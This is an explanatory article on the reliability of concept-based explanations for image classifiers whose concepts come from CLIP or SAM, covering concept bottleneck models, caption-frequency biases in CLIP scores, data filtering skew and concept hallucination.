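# Can concept-based explanations be trusted when their concepts come from CLIP or SAM?

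## What is a concept-based explanation, and what do CLIP and SAM contribute to it?

A concept-based explanation explains an image model's output using concepts that people can name and check in the picture. If a classifier labels a photo "crow", the explanation might give "black wings" as the main reason, with a score for how much they contributed. Most older methods produce heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that mattered. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) points out that a heatmap shows where a model attends but not what it recognises there. A bright patch over a bird's head could mean that the model relied on the beak or on the colour of the feathers.

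Every concept-based explanation needs a concept extractor, a component that turns the image into concepts. The first extractors learned from labels that people had written for each image. Many systems now use large pretrained models instead, mainly CLIP and SAM. CLIP, from OpenAI, scores how well a text fits an image. SAM, Meta's Segment Anything Model, divides an image into segments. Neither model was trained to explain classifiers, and a system that uses one as its extractor also inherits its errors. An inherited bias is a systematic error in the concepts that comes from the pretrained extractor rather than from the task's own data.

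### Two functions and a sum

The most studied design is the concept bottleneck model, or CBM. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as two functions:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image and g is the extractor, which returns one number per concept, called the concept score. The function f then turns these scores into a predicted class ŷ. The model is called a "bottleneck" because the image affects the prediction only through the scores.

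In most CBMs f is linear. Each class i has a weight w for every concept, and its total is

total for class i = w(i,1)·c(1) + w(i,2)·c(2) + … + w(i,k)·c(k) + b(i)

where the c's are the k concept scores and b is a constant. The class with the highest total wins. Each product of weight and score is that concept's contribution, and the explanation is the list of the largest contributions.

This example uses invented numbers and a classifier with two classes, three concepts and constants of zero. The photo shows a crow on a beach.

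| Concept | Score | Weight for "crow" | Contribution to "crow" | Weight for "gull" | Contribution to "gull" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black wings | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| yellow beak | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| sea | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 1.35 |
| Total | | | 2.3 | | −1.45 |

The model predicts "crow". The black wings and the lack of a yellow beak count toward that answer, and the sea counts slightly against it. Concept scores can be negative because *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) and later papers rescale each concept's scores to average zero over the training images. A score of −1.0 means the image shows less of the concept than average, and the printed explanation puts "NOT" before the concept's name.

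Because f receives only the scores, a user can change one and run f again. Koh and colleagues imagine a radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur on a knee x-ray is an artifact and corrects its score to see whether the diagnosis changes. They call such corrections interventions, and in their simulations these made the models substantially more accurate. But correcting the bone spur score only makes sense if it tracks bone spurs, which depends on how g learned the concept.

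### Why CLIP took over the labelling

Koh and colleagues could train g because two existing datasets had the labels they needed. One has 36,369 knee x-rays, for which radiologists had graded ten clinical findings. The other has 11,788 bird photos with 112 yes-or-no attributes each, or about 1.3 million judgements. The bird labels were noisy, so the researchers took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. A CBM trained on these labels, learning the concepts first and then the classes, got 3.4% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9.3% when the researchers tried to read the same concepts out of an ordinary classifier.

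Few tasks come with concept labels, and in medicine it may be hard to find people qualified to add them. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes a chest x-ray dataset in which a layperson can recognise a fracture, but an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings take a radiologist. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, attribute the poor scaling of label-trained concept bottleneck models (CBMs) to this human effort. Oikarinen and colleagues built a CBM with 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1.28 million training photos. Labelling every photo for every concept by hand would take nearly 5.8 billion judgements, and each new concept would add another 1.28 million.

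Running CLIP produces a number for each of those pairs. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, and took at most 20,000 pairs per term. The core of the list of terms was every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

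The model has two halves. An image encoder, E_I, turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, E_T, turns a text into a vector of the same length. In training, CLIP processed 32,768 pairs at a time and compared every image in the batch with every text. The training objective raised the cosine similarity of the pairs that belonged together and lowered it for all the others. To use the result as an extractor, one writes concept j as a text t(j) and computes

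c(j) = cos(E_I(x), E_T(t(j))) = E_I(x) · E_T(t(j)) / (‖E_I(x)‖ ‖E_T(t(j))‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It lies between −1 and 1 and is larger when they point in more similar directions. Scoring an image for "striped" doesn't require collecting photos of striped things, and adding a concept takes one pass through the text encoder. But CLIP learned which caption goes with which photo, and a caption doesn't necessarily list what the photo shows. A high score means that the text suits the picture, which usually but not always means that the concept is present.

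### The usual pipeline and its variants

*If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examines CBMs whose concept scores or training labels come from a vision-language model (VLM) such as CLIP instead of from people. These can be called VLM-labelled CBMs. They follow much the same steps, all of which appear in the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues.

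A language model writes the concept vocabulary, which is the list of concepts that explanations may use. Oikarinen and colleagues ask GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, its superclasses, and the things most commonly seen around it. They skip the last question for birds, but otherwise the vocabulary includes an object's surroundings by design, so a background concept in an explanation is not necessarily a mistake. Filters then remove concepts that are too long, that nearly repeat a class name or another concept, or that have low CLIP scores even on the training images that match them best. On ImageNet, the filters cut an initial list of 9,087 concepts roughly in half.

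Next, CLIP scores every training image against every concept. Some systems pass these scores straight to f, while others use them as labels to train their own extractor. The last step is to train f on the ordinary class labels, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The label-free CBM keeps 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read. It classifies 72% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 76% for the network it started from.

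Five systems recur in this literature:

- LaBo, which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) present in *Language in a Bottle*, has GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class and selects phrases from them that tell the classes apart and cover their varied appearance. The dot product of CLIP's image and text vectors serves directly as the score, so the extractor needs no training at all.
- Label-free CBMs start from any existing network and train a new layer on top of it, until each unit in that layer rises and falls with CLIP's score for one concept. CLIP drops out once training ends, but the layer has learned to copy its scores.
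- In post-hoc CBMs, the work of Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, the features of a frozen network meet one direction per concept, which comes either from labelled example images in another dataset or from CLIP's text encoder. The CLIP route requires CLIP's own image encoder as the network, and an optional hybrid version adds a second path from the features to the class that skips the concepts.
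- For VLG-CBM, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replace the cosine with Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a text, and count a concept as present if it gets a confident box. Concepts that never get a box drop out of the vocabulary, which is how the method weeds out invisible ones such as "loud music".
- Discover-then-Name turns the order around: Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, first break CLIP's features into recurring directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few active units, and then name each direction after the closest of 20,000 common English words. Nobody can fix the vocabulary in advance, and the names themselves rest on CLIP's similarity score.

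Four of the five use CLIP, though post-hoc CBMs do so only when they get their concepts from text. The fifth, VLG-CBM, uses another pretrained model that connects text and images, so it may inherit that model's biases instead. One reason to accept this risk is accuracy. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced concepts learned from labelled images with CLIP concepts, classification accuracy rose from 78% to 83% on CIFAR-10 and from 52% to 60% on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photos. They also warn that CLIP is less reliable on specialist concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in a melanoma.

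### Regions from SAM

SAM contributes regions. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes how it was trained for promptable segmentation, which means that given a click or a box, it outlines an object there. The training dataset holds 1.1 billion outlines on 11 million images but no object names, because the annotators who started it marked objects they could name without recording the names. Prompted with a regular grid of points, SAM can segment a whole image automatically. An explanation method can then group segments that the model under study represents similarly and present each group as a concept. HU-MCD, one of the methods that Kumar and Ahuja review, uses SAM to find its concepts. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every match, after training on four million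 different phrases. It also estimates whether the phrase applies to the image at all, and multiplies each region's score by this presence score. SAM 3 can thus provide concept scores as well as regions, and since it matches texts to images with a pair of aligned encoders, as CLIP does, the same questions apply to it.

### Inside the classifier or beside it

The harm from a biased extractor depends on where the extractor sits. In a VLM-labelled CBM, it is part of the classifier. Suppose the extractor in the example above scores black wings too low whenever the sea is in view, and gives the crow on the beach −0.5 instead of 2.0. The total for "crow" falls to −0.7 and the total for "gull" rises to 1.05, so the classifier predicts "gull". The explanation lists the sea (+1.35) and the absence of black wings (+0.5). The bias has led to a wrong prediction and put a false entry in the explanation.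 But the explanation still correctly shows how the classifier reached its prediction, and a user who looks at the photo may notice that the bird does have black wings. The same can happen in a label-free CBM, where CLIP no longer runs, because the concept layer learned from CLIP's scores.

The extractor can also stand beside a classifier that works without it. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, found that a simple linear map carries the features of many vision models into CLIP's space. They fit a matrix W and a vector b so that, averaged over the training images,

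‖Wᵀ·h(x) + b − E_I(x)‖²

is as small as possible, where h(x) stands for the other model's features. After that, anyone can compare those features with any text. For "in a tree", the map applied to a network that had never learned from text ranked highest the ImageNet classes whose photos often do show something in a tree. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* to explain two older image classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to describe a classifier's decisions in text.

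None of these classifiers uses CLIP to make its predictions. If CLIP misidentifies wings near water, a separate classifier may still recognise the crow by its wings, while the description attributes the prediction to something else. CLIP's bias then makes the description wrong without affecting the prediction. An auditor who trusts the description may look for a nonexistent fault in the classifier or miss a real one.

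Canizales and colleagues guard against part of this by erasing a concept from the classifier's features and checking whether the prediction changes. This keeps a concept that made no difference from being presented as a reason for the prediction. The test shows that a direction in the features affects the output, but it doesn't establish whether CLIP's name for that direction is accurate.

The same tool can be used to explain an existing model or to build a CBM. Moayeri and colleagues also used their linear map in a CBM for a ten-class dataset, which reached 93.8% class accuracy. A bigger worry is that someone builds a CBM from an existing network and mistakenly presents its explanations as explanations of that network. Kumar and Ahuja caution against this confusion, since a CBM is meant to replace the original model. If one model gets 76% of the ImageNet test images right and the other 72%,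 as in the figures above, they give different answers on at least 4% of the images. On those images, the CBM explains a decision that the original network never made.

### Right about the image, faithful to the model

A concept-based explanation can be correct in two senses. Concept accuracy is how well a concept score matches the real presence of the concept in the image. Checking it requires images with trustworthy concept labels. Faithfulness to the model is how well the explanation reflects what drove the output, which can be checked only with access to the model. Kumar and Ahuja measure faithfulness by trying to reproduce the model's outputs from the explanation alone, using a function simple enough for a person to follow. The closer the reproduced outputs are to the model's, the more faithful the explanation. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024)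 instead changes the concept inside the model's hidden layers and records how much the output changes.

The literature uses the word "faithfulness" carelessly. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) call an extractor faithful if it makes the smallest possible error against the true concepts on the task's images. This defines concept accuracy, as they more or less acknowledge when they distinguish their definition from others. Srivastava and colleagues also use "faithfulness" to mean that the predicted concepts match the image. A paper that reports "improved faithfulness" may therefore not show what drove the model's predictions.

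An explanation can be faithful to the model even when its concepts are wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues show an ImageNet photo of a strainer that their CBM labelled "poke bonnet", a type of hat. The concept "a hat" had a score of 2.70, although there was no hat in the photo. When they set that score to zero, the prediction changed to "strainer", so the explanation had correctly identified what caused the wrong label.

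A network can also detect a concept correctly without using it to predict the class. Koh and colleagues discuss networks that compute shared features and then branch, with one branch predicting the concepts and the other predicting the class. Such a network may correctly detect a bone spur and also grade the arthritis as severe. Citing the bone spur as the reason for the grade would still be a guess, because the network doesn't compute the grade from the concept score, so overwriting the score doesn't change the grade. The design is still tempting because it misclassified 16.2% of test photos in the bird data, compared with 19.9% for the best CBM.

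In a plain CBM, the full list of concept contributions needs no faithfulness check, because the contributions add up to the class score. Kumar and Ahuja say the same of models with built-in explanations in general, but this is wrong for the hybrid post-hoc CBM, which has a second path that bypasses the concepts. With concepts from labelled images, class accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 52% without that path and 68% with it, so the listed concepts cannot explain a substantial share of the hybrid's correct predictions. Even without a second path, the explanation a user sees can be unfaithful, because it usually shows only the largest few contributions. Srivastava and colleagues found that in label-free CBMs a significant part of the total comes from concepts further down the list.

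## How does skewed training data end up in a concept score?

CLIP is trained to match captions to photos, and its concept scores are a by-product of that training. The effect of skewed captions on a score depends on which score is best for the matching task, and we can work this out with basic probability theory.

### The matching task

Let N be the number of image-text pairs in a training batch, and let s(x,t) be the cosine between image x and text t, multiplied by a scaling factor. CLIP learns this factor too, and by the end of training it is 100, according to *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024). Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, give the training objective in a form equivalent to this:

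loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp s(xᵢ,tᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xᵢ,tₖ) ) + log( exp s(xᵢ,tᵢ) / Σₖ exp s(xₖ,tᵢ) ) ]

The fraction in the first logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The second fraction is the probability of the correct image for text i. The loss falls as these probabilities rise, so what an image shows affects the loss only if it helps the model match the image with its caption.

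### What the best possible score measures

A batch that contains an image x also contains N texts. One of them is the caption of x, so it comes from p(t|x), the distribution of captions for such an image. The other texts belong to other images and are in effect random draws from p(t), the distribution of all captions in the training data.

1. If text j is the true partner, the probability of getting exactly these texts is p(tⱼ|x) times p(tₖ) for every other text k.
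2. Beforehand, every text is equally likely to be the partner. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is text j is the product from step 1 divided by the sum of all N such products.
3. Dividing top and bottom by p(t₁)·p(t₂)·…·p(t_N) leaves r(x,tⱼ) / [r(x,t₁) + … + r(x,t_N)], where r(x,t) = p(t|x) / p(t).
4. The model's guess is exp s(x,tⱼ) / [exp s(x,t₁) + … + exp s(x,t_N)]. The average loss is lowest when the guess equals the true probability, so exp s(x,t) has to be proportional to r(x,t).

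Taking logarithms gives the ideal score:

s(x,t) = log [ p(t|x) / p(t) ] + constant

So far, the constant could differ from image to image. But CLIP also matches images to texts, which leads to the same ratio with a constant that can differ only from text to text. Both results can hold only if the constant is the same for all pairs.

*CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) derives the ratio this way. Uesaka and colleagues state the result as a proposition and call the log ratio pointwise mutual information (PMI), its usual name. PMI is positive if a caption is more common with this image than with images in general, and zero if it is equally common.

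Uesaka and colleagues' result assumes an unlimited batch size and a score that can be any function of image and text. The real score has to be a cosine between two vectors of fixed length, and they note that this may be too restrictive and that training may not find the optimum anyway. Uchiyama and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data, with 8 or 16 made-up captions and clusters of points for images, where they could calculate the true ratio. Small models trained with CLIP's objective reproduced it with correlations above 0.99 in every setting. These tests were far simpler than training on 400 million real image-text pairs, so the formula is best read as what training pushes the scores toward, not as an exact account of CLIP's outputs.

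Even so, the formula contains only caption frequencies. Hardly anyone captions a photo of a crow "has two wings". If that phrase is no more common in captions of crow photos than in captions of other photos, its ideal score for a crow photo is the same as an unrelated text's, even though the wings are visible.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the word "nurse" occurs in 0.1% of all captions, 4% of captions of women in hospital scenes, and 1% of captions of men in the same scenes wearing the same clothes. For simplicity, the example treats "a caption with the word nurse" as a single text and sets the constant to zero.

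| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Captions with "nurse" | 4% | 1% |
| Divided by the overall 0.1% | 40 | 10 |
| Ideal score (natural logarithm) | 3.69 | 2.30 |
| The same as a cosine (divided by 100) | 0.037 | 0.023 |

The gap is 1.39, or about 0.014 as a cosine, which is meaningful because all the ideal cosines lie close together. If every caption of an image contained "nurse", the ratio would be 1,000 and the cosine 0.069, so the gap between the women and the men is a fifth of the difference between no association and certainty. Many CBMs also rescale each concept's scores. If the cosines for "nurse" had a standard deviation of 0.02 across the training images, dividing by it would turn the gap into 0.7, which is large enough to change a class total.

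Both scores are exactly right as estimates of caption frequency, but as measures of whether each person is a nurse, they differ even though the two people's clothes and surroundings give the same evidence.

### Rare concepts and skewed associations

A word doesn't get a lower ideal score just for being rare, because the formula divides by p(t). But real encoders do worse on rare concepts because they have few examples to learn from. More data of the same kind should help, but it wouldn't change the 40 and the 10 in the example.

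A Google DeepMind study fits this reading. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained once through 100 billion image-text pairs with one trained ten times through 10 billion, using the same amount of computing. The model trained on 100 billion pairs correctly guessed where household photos from around the world came from 41.7% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the other model. The two models scored about the same on standard benchmarks, and their associations between gender and occupation were also about the same.

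Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested more directly whether associations matter apart from rarity. They computed the PMI of word pairs from how often the words appear together in the captions of LAION-400M, a public dataset of 400 million image-caption pairs. This PMI is between two words rather than between an image and a text, but it also removes the effect of each word's own frequency. They then used an image generator to create 200,000 scenes, each combining an ImageNet object with something else, and tested how accurately a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M identified the object. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of word pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. Using the largest of four models narrowed the gap only from 14.8 points to 13.4.

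The gap doesn't seem to come from the image generator drawing unusual combinations badly. Qu and Xie found its images realistic even for unusual pairs, and the gap was still 10 points when they used real photos with a small picture of another object pasted onto each. They measured the encoder's class predictions, not explanations, but those predictions are based on the same cosine that serves as a concept score.

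Asking a chat model about each concept instead of computing a cosine similarity doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. LLaVA, a chat model that uses CLIP to encode images, tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that often occur together, whatever the right answer was.

### Which captions get into the data

OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so researchers study public datasets built to resemble it. Their raw material is alt-text, the description that a website attaches to an image. Website owners are supposed to write it for people who use screen readers, but they often write it to rank higher in search engines, as Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) point out in *Who's in and who's out?*

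Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web. In a sample of 100,000 captions, a language detector classified 35.5% as English, more than any other language. Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *MetaCLIP 2* that English makes up 44% of their own web collection. In Wang and colleagues' dataset of 100 billion pairs, Bengali, Filipino, Hindi, Hebrew, Maori, Swahili and Telugu each account for only 0.001% to 0.267%.

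Most of these pairs never reach a model, because dataset builders filter out captions that don't seem to fit their images, usually with CLIP itself. LAION-400M keeps pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, and the standard filter for CommonPool keeps the top 30%. When Hong and colleagues applied the CommonPool filter, 48% of the English captions passed. This implies that only about 20% of the non-English captions did, and that English rose from about a third of the data to 57%.

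After English, languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French had the highest pass rates. Websites with Western country domains or servers passed more often than others, and American and British news sites passed more often than news sites elsewhere. Stock photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any category, so the filtered data contains a larger share of staged photos than the web does.

Much of the Western advantage comes from language. When Hong and colleagues looked at English captions alone, the differences between countries were smaller and didn't always hold. They also can't rule out that some websites have better alt-text, in which case even an unbiased filter would favour those sites. The cause makes little difference to the resulting model, since it learns from whatever data remains.

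Filtering by CLIP score can also strengthen associations already in the data. In the invented example, a photo of a male nurse with the caption "nurse" has a cosine 0.014 lower than a similar photo of a woman. Near the cutoff, the filter would drop more of the photos of men, and the next model would learn from captions with a ratio even more lopsided than 40 to 10. Hong and colleagues found that captions mentioning a man and the word "technology" or "career" passed filtering more often than captions mentioning a woman and the same word.

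### What happened when researchers translated the captions

A Japanese caption may fail the filter because it describes the image poorly or because the filter can't process Japanese. To separate these causes, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, translated all the captions in a pool of 128 million image-text pairs into English before filtering. Their filter was a network made for selecting data, which scores image-text fit much as CLIP does. They then trained CLIP models from scratch, all with the same architecture and number of training steps.

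They tested the models on ImageNet and on GeoDE, a set of photos of everyday objects from six world regions. For GeoDE, the table gives each model's accuracy in the region where it did worst.

| Training data | Pairs (millions) | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions, filtered | 25.6 | 31.6% | 68.8% |
| The same images with translated captions | 25.6 | 30.4% | 66.8% |
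| All captions translated, then filtered | 25.6 | 32.9% | 70.9% |
| Only captions originally in English, filtered | 16.0 | 28.3% | 66.6% |
| The first and third sets together | 51.2 | 33.6% | 72.5% |

Translation alone made the model worse, probably because it added errors. The improvement came from filtering again after translation, which let in images that the filter had previously rejected. A third of the images in the new set were not in the old one, and most captions now came from other languages. With the top 30% of pairs kept in each case, average accuracy on GeoDE rose by 4.2 points. The largest gain was 5.5 points, on photos from Africa. Nguyen and colleagues hadn't expected this, since African languages make up only a small part of the data.

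The newly admitted images look different from those with English captions. Using only the image, a simple classifier correctly identified whether the caption was originally in English 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, stoves with English captions look quite unlike those with captions in other languages. CLIP trained on an English-language dataset therefore learns a narrower range of appearances for "stove", even though the word is common.

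All these models are small, and the gains are modest. But their training data came from the same pool of web pages, so the experiment shows that part of the skew comes from the filter rather than the web.

### Newer data and encoders

MetaCLIP 2, which Meta published in July 2025, drops the English filter. Meta lists words and phrases from more than 300 languages, searches for them in captions in the same language, and limits how many pairs the common entries contribute. Like the cap on search terms in the original CLIP, this limit balances how often words occur but doesn't change who or what appears in their photos. If most photos captioned "nurse" show women, a smaller random sample of those photos will too.

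Chuang and colleagues also trained one model on English pairs and another on the same number of pairs from all languages. The worldwide data raised accuracy on a landmark test from 52.8% to 65.8%, but accuracy stayed at 37.2% on Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from many countries. At an equal number of pairs, most of the gain is therefore in recognising landmarks, although they describe the overall result as significantly better performance on cultural diversity.

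Google changed the training data more cautiously for SigLIP 2. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) took 90% of the training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages, and filtered the data to reduce gender biases. The model did better than its predecessor on several geographic tests, but showed little or no improvement when results were broken down by income and region. Tschannen and colleagues also changed the training method, so the gains may not come from the data. SigLIP models also use a different contrastive loss, which treats each image-text pair as a separate decision about whether the two match. Uchiyama and colleagues show that the ideal score under this loss is the same log ratio, so changing the loss doesn't remove the dependence on captions.

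The five concept systems described earlier predate these encoders. Replacing CLIP with a newer model would require recomputing the concept scores and retraining the classifier.

### Where else skew can enter

Even a perfect encoder would leave three other ways for skew to get into an explanation.

Skew can enter through the concept vocabulary. A language model that lists the features of a bride may mention a white dress and a veil but not a red sari. The explanation for a photo of an Indian bride in a red sari then has no concept for what she is wearing. The label-free CBM can make such gaps worse because it removes concepts with low CLIP scores. If CLIP learned a garment badly, the filter may remove that garment from the vocabulary, and someone who checks only the remaining scores won't see that it is missing.

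Skew can come from the images used to fit the concepts. Post-hoc CBMs can learn a concept from labelled example photos. If most of the "striped" examples are zebras, the learned direction may partly represent grassland. Label-free CBMs don't need such examples, but their concept layer learns to copy CLIP's scores only on the task's own photos. Nguyen and colleagues cite an estimate that 53% of ImageNet's images come from America and Great Britain. On photos unlike the ones it was trained on, the layer's scores may differ from CLIP's in ways nobody has checked.

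Explanations often use a threshold to turn a concept's score into a yes or a no. When a CBM rescales its scores to average zero, the average becomes the threshold, so changing the training images can move it. A fixed cutoff can turn a difference of degree into a yes-or-no difference. With a cutoff of 3 on the ideal scores above, the women count as nurses and the men don't. The same cutoff also excludes common words. A word that occurs in 10% of all captions can be at most ten times as frequent with any particular image, which limits its ideal score to 2.30. It would fall below the cutoff even if every caption for an image contained it.

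## Does a high CLIP score mean that the concept is in the image?

If CLIP's scores follow caption frequencies, any photo whose caption is likely to mention a tail should score high for "tail", even if no tail is visible. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested how much the score depends on the tail itself.

### A test that holds the class fixed

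Each run of the test used a class, a concept that usually goes with it, and another class that never has the concept. One triplet was tiger cat, tail and gondola. For this triplet, the test averaged CLIP's score for "tail" over each of three randomly drawn groups of photos: tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without one, and gondolas. If the score tracks tails, it should be high for the first group and low for the other two. If it tracks the class instead, it should be high for both groups of cats.

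The test covers 29 triplets from three datasets. ImageNet has photos of everyday objects, and the outlines of their parts come from a separate annotation project. MonumAI has 908 photos of monuments in four architectural styles, with concepts such as the trefoil arch, which is typical of Gothic buildings. CUB is the bird dataset described earlier.

| Dataset | Class with the concept visible | Same class, concept absent | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
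|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 0.40 |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 0.50 |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 0.40 |

The scores appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the photos without the concept had a higher average score than the photos with it. On CUB, the failure rate is 0.50. A score that contained no information about whether the concept is visible would give the same rate, because either group would be equally likely to have the higher average.

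On ImageNet, the average CLIP score rises by 0.17 when the concept is visible and by 4.36, about 26 times as much, when the image belongs to the right class. On MonumAI the ratio is about 20, and on CUB the average is slightly lower when the concept is visible. The score therefore depends mostly on the class and can be high even when the concept is absent, which Kazmierczak and colleagues call concept hallucination.

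The classes being compared can be as different as tiger cats and gondolas. A fourth group, such as other animals with tails, would have shown how much a tail raises the score when there is no cat. The test may also make CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. Photos missing the concept are often close-ups, which Kazmierczak and colleagues say tend to raise the score. And on CUB, the concept locations come from the detector Grounding DINO rather than from people. When it misses a wingtip, the photo ends up in the wrong group, which brings the two averages closer together. But the detector's errors can't explain the small gaps on the other two datasets.

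This test measures the raw CLIP score, which LaBo uses directly and label-free CBMs learn to copy. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined the explanations themselves in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*. They asked GPT-4o whether each of the concepts that contributed most to a prediction was present in the photo.

| Share of top concepts judged present | CUB | ImageNet animals |
|---|---|---|
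| Label-free CBM | 45% | 58% |
| LaBo | 73% | 64% |
| VLG-CBM | 68% | 76% |

These figures are rough because GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but they suggest that about a quarter or more of the main reasons in these explanations refer to something that isn't in the picture.

Models trained on human labels can have the same problem. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species-wide labels of Koh and colleagues agree with the original photo-by-photo annotations only about 82% of the time. Annotator error explains some of the disagreement, but agreement rises only to 84% for the judgements the annotators were most certain of. A model that reported only what each photo shows would therefore disagree with roughly a fifth of the species-wide labels. The CBM of Koh and colleagues disagreed with only 3.4% of them, so it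 must often have predicted what is typical of the species.

### Why CLIP calls a lemon purple

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, showed CLIP a picture of a lemon next to an eggplant. They scored five versions of the sentence "In this picture, the color of the lemon is …", each ending in a different colour. "Purple" scored highest for the lemon, and "yellow" scored highest for the eggplant.

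In a repeat of this test with 494 pictures of two fruits or vegetables on a white background, CLIP chose the right colour for 1% of the pictures and the other object's colour for 93%. Random guessing would have been right 20% of the time, so CLIP's errors were systematic. With only one object in the picture, CLIP was right 93% of the time.

Yamada and colleagues call this concept association bias. In their explanation, CLIP treats both the picture and the sentence as a bag of concepts, with no record of which colour belongs to which object. The word "lemon" already accounts for most of the yellow in the picture, because lemons are usually yellow. It doesn't account for the eggplant, but "purple" partly does.

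A calculation with invented numbers shows how cosine similarity produces this result. The words "lemon", "yellow", "eggplant" and "purple" each have a vector of length 1. The cosine is 0.8 between "lemon" and "yellow", 0.8 between "eggplant" and "purple", and 0 between all other pairs. The picture's vector is the sum of all four word vectors, and each text's vector is the sum of the vectors for its two words.

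| Text | Dot product with the picture | Length of the text vector | Cosine with the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| yellow lemon | 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.71 |
| purple lemon | 3.6 | 1.41 | 0.95 |

The dot products are equal, but the vectors for "yellow" and "lemon" point in similar directions, so their sum is longer. Cosine similarity divides by that length, which gives the correct text a lower score, in effect because its two words are partly redundant.

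If the lemon is red and the eggplant is green, neither colour is associated with its object, so the same calculation gives a tie between "red lemon" and "green lemon". Yamada and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of oddly coloured fruit and vegetables. CLIP chose the right colour 44% of the time and the other object's colour 52% of the time, which is close to a tie.

A sum of one vector per object reasonably approximates how CLIP represents a scene. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) studied artificial scenes with two objects and found that this sum explained 75% to 84% of the variation in CLIP's image vectors and at least 90% in its text vectors.

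The bias also affects parts, which make up much of a typical concept vocabulary. Yamada and colleagues had CLIP complete sentences such as "In this picture, the human has …" for scenes with two objects, and CLIP again tended to choose the other object's part. The same mechanism may contribute to concept hallucination, because "tail" partly accounts for a cat even when the tail is out of view, just as "purple" partly accounts for an eggplant.

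CLIP's training does little to discourage the model from ignoring which attribute belongs to which object. Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, considers a simplified version of the training task in which the model compares the right caption with one wrong caption. Let q be the probability that both captions contain exactly the same objects and attributes, as in "yellow lemon and purple eggplant" and "purple lemon and yellow eggplant". Lo proves that ignoring these pairings raises the average loss by at most q · log 2, plus a term that is tiny if captions with different words are easy to tell apart. If q is one in a million, the first term is less than 0.000001.

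OFA, a model trained only to predict its output one piece at a time, gave the right colour for 86% of the naturally coloured pairs and the other object's colour for 8%. So not every model that combines images and text has this bias.

### The encoders know more than the score shows

CLIP's image vectors contain information about which colour belongs to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) trained linear classifiers to read the colour of a given object from the image vector of an artificial scene with two objects. With eight colours to choose from, the classifiers were right 96% of the time on combinations they hadn't seen in training. The same test on text vectors gave 100%. But CLIP itself chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

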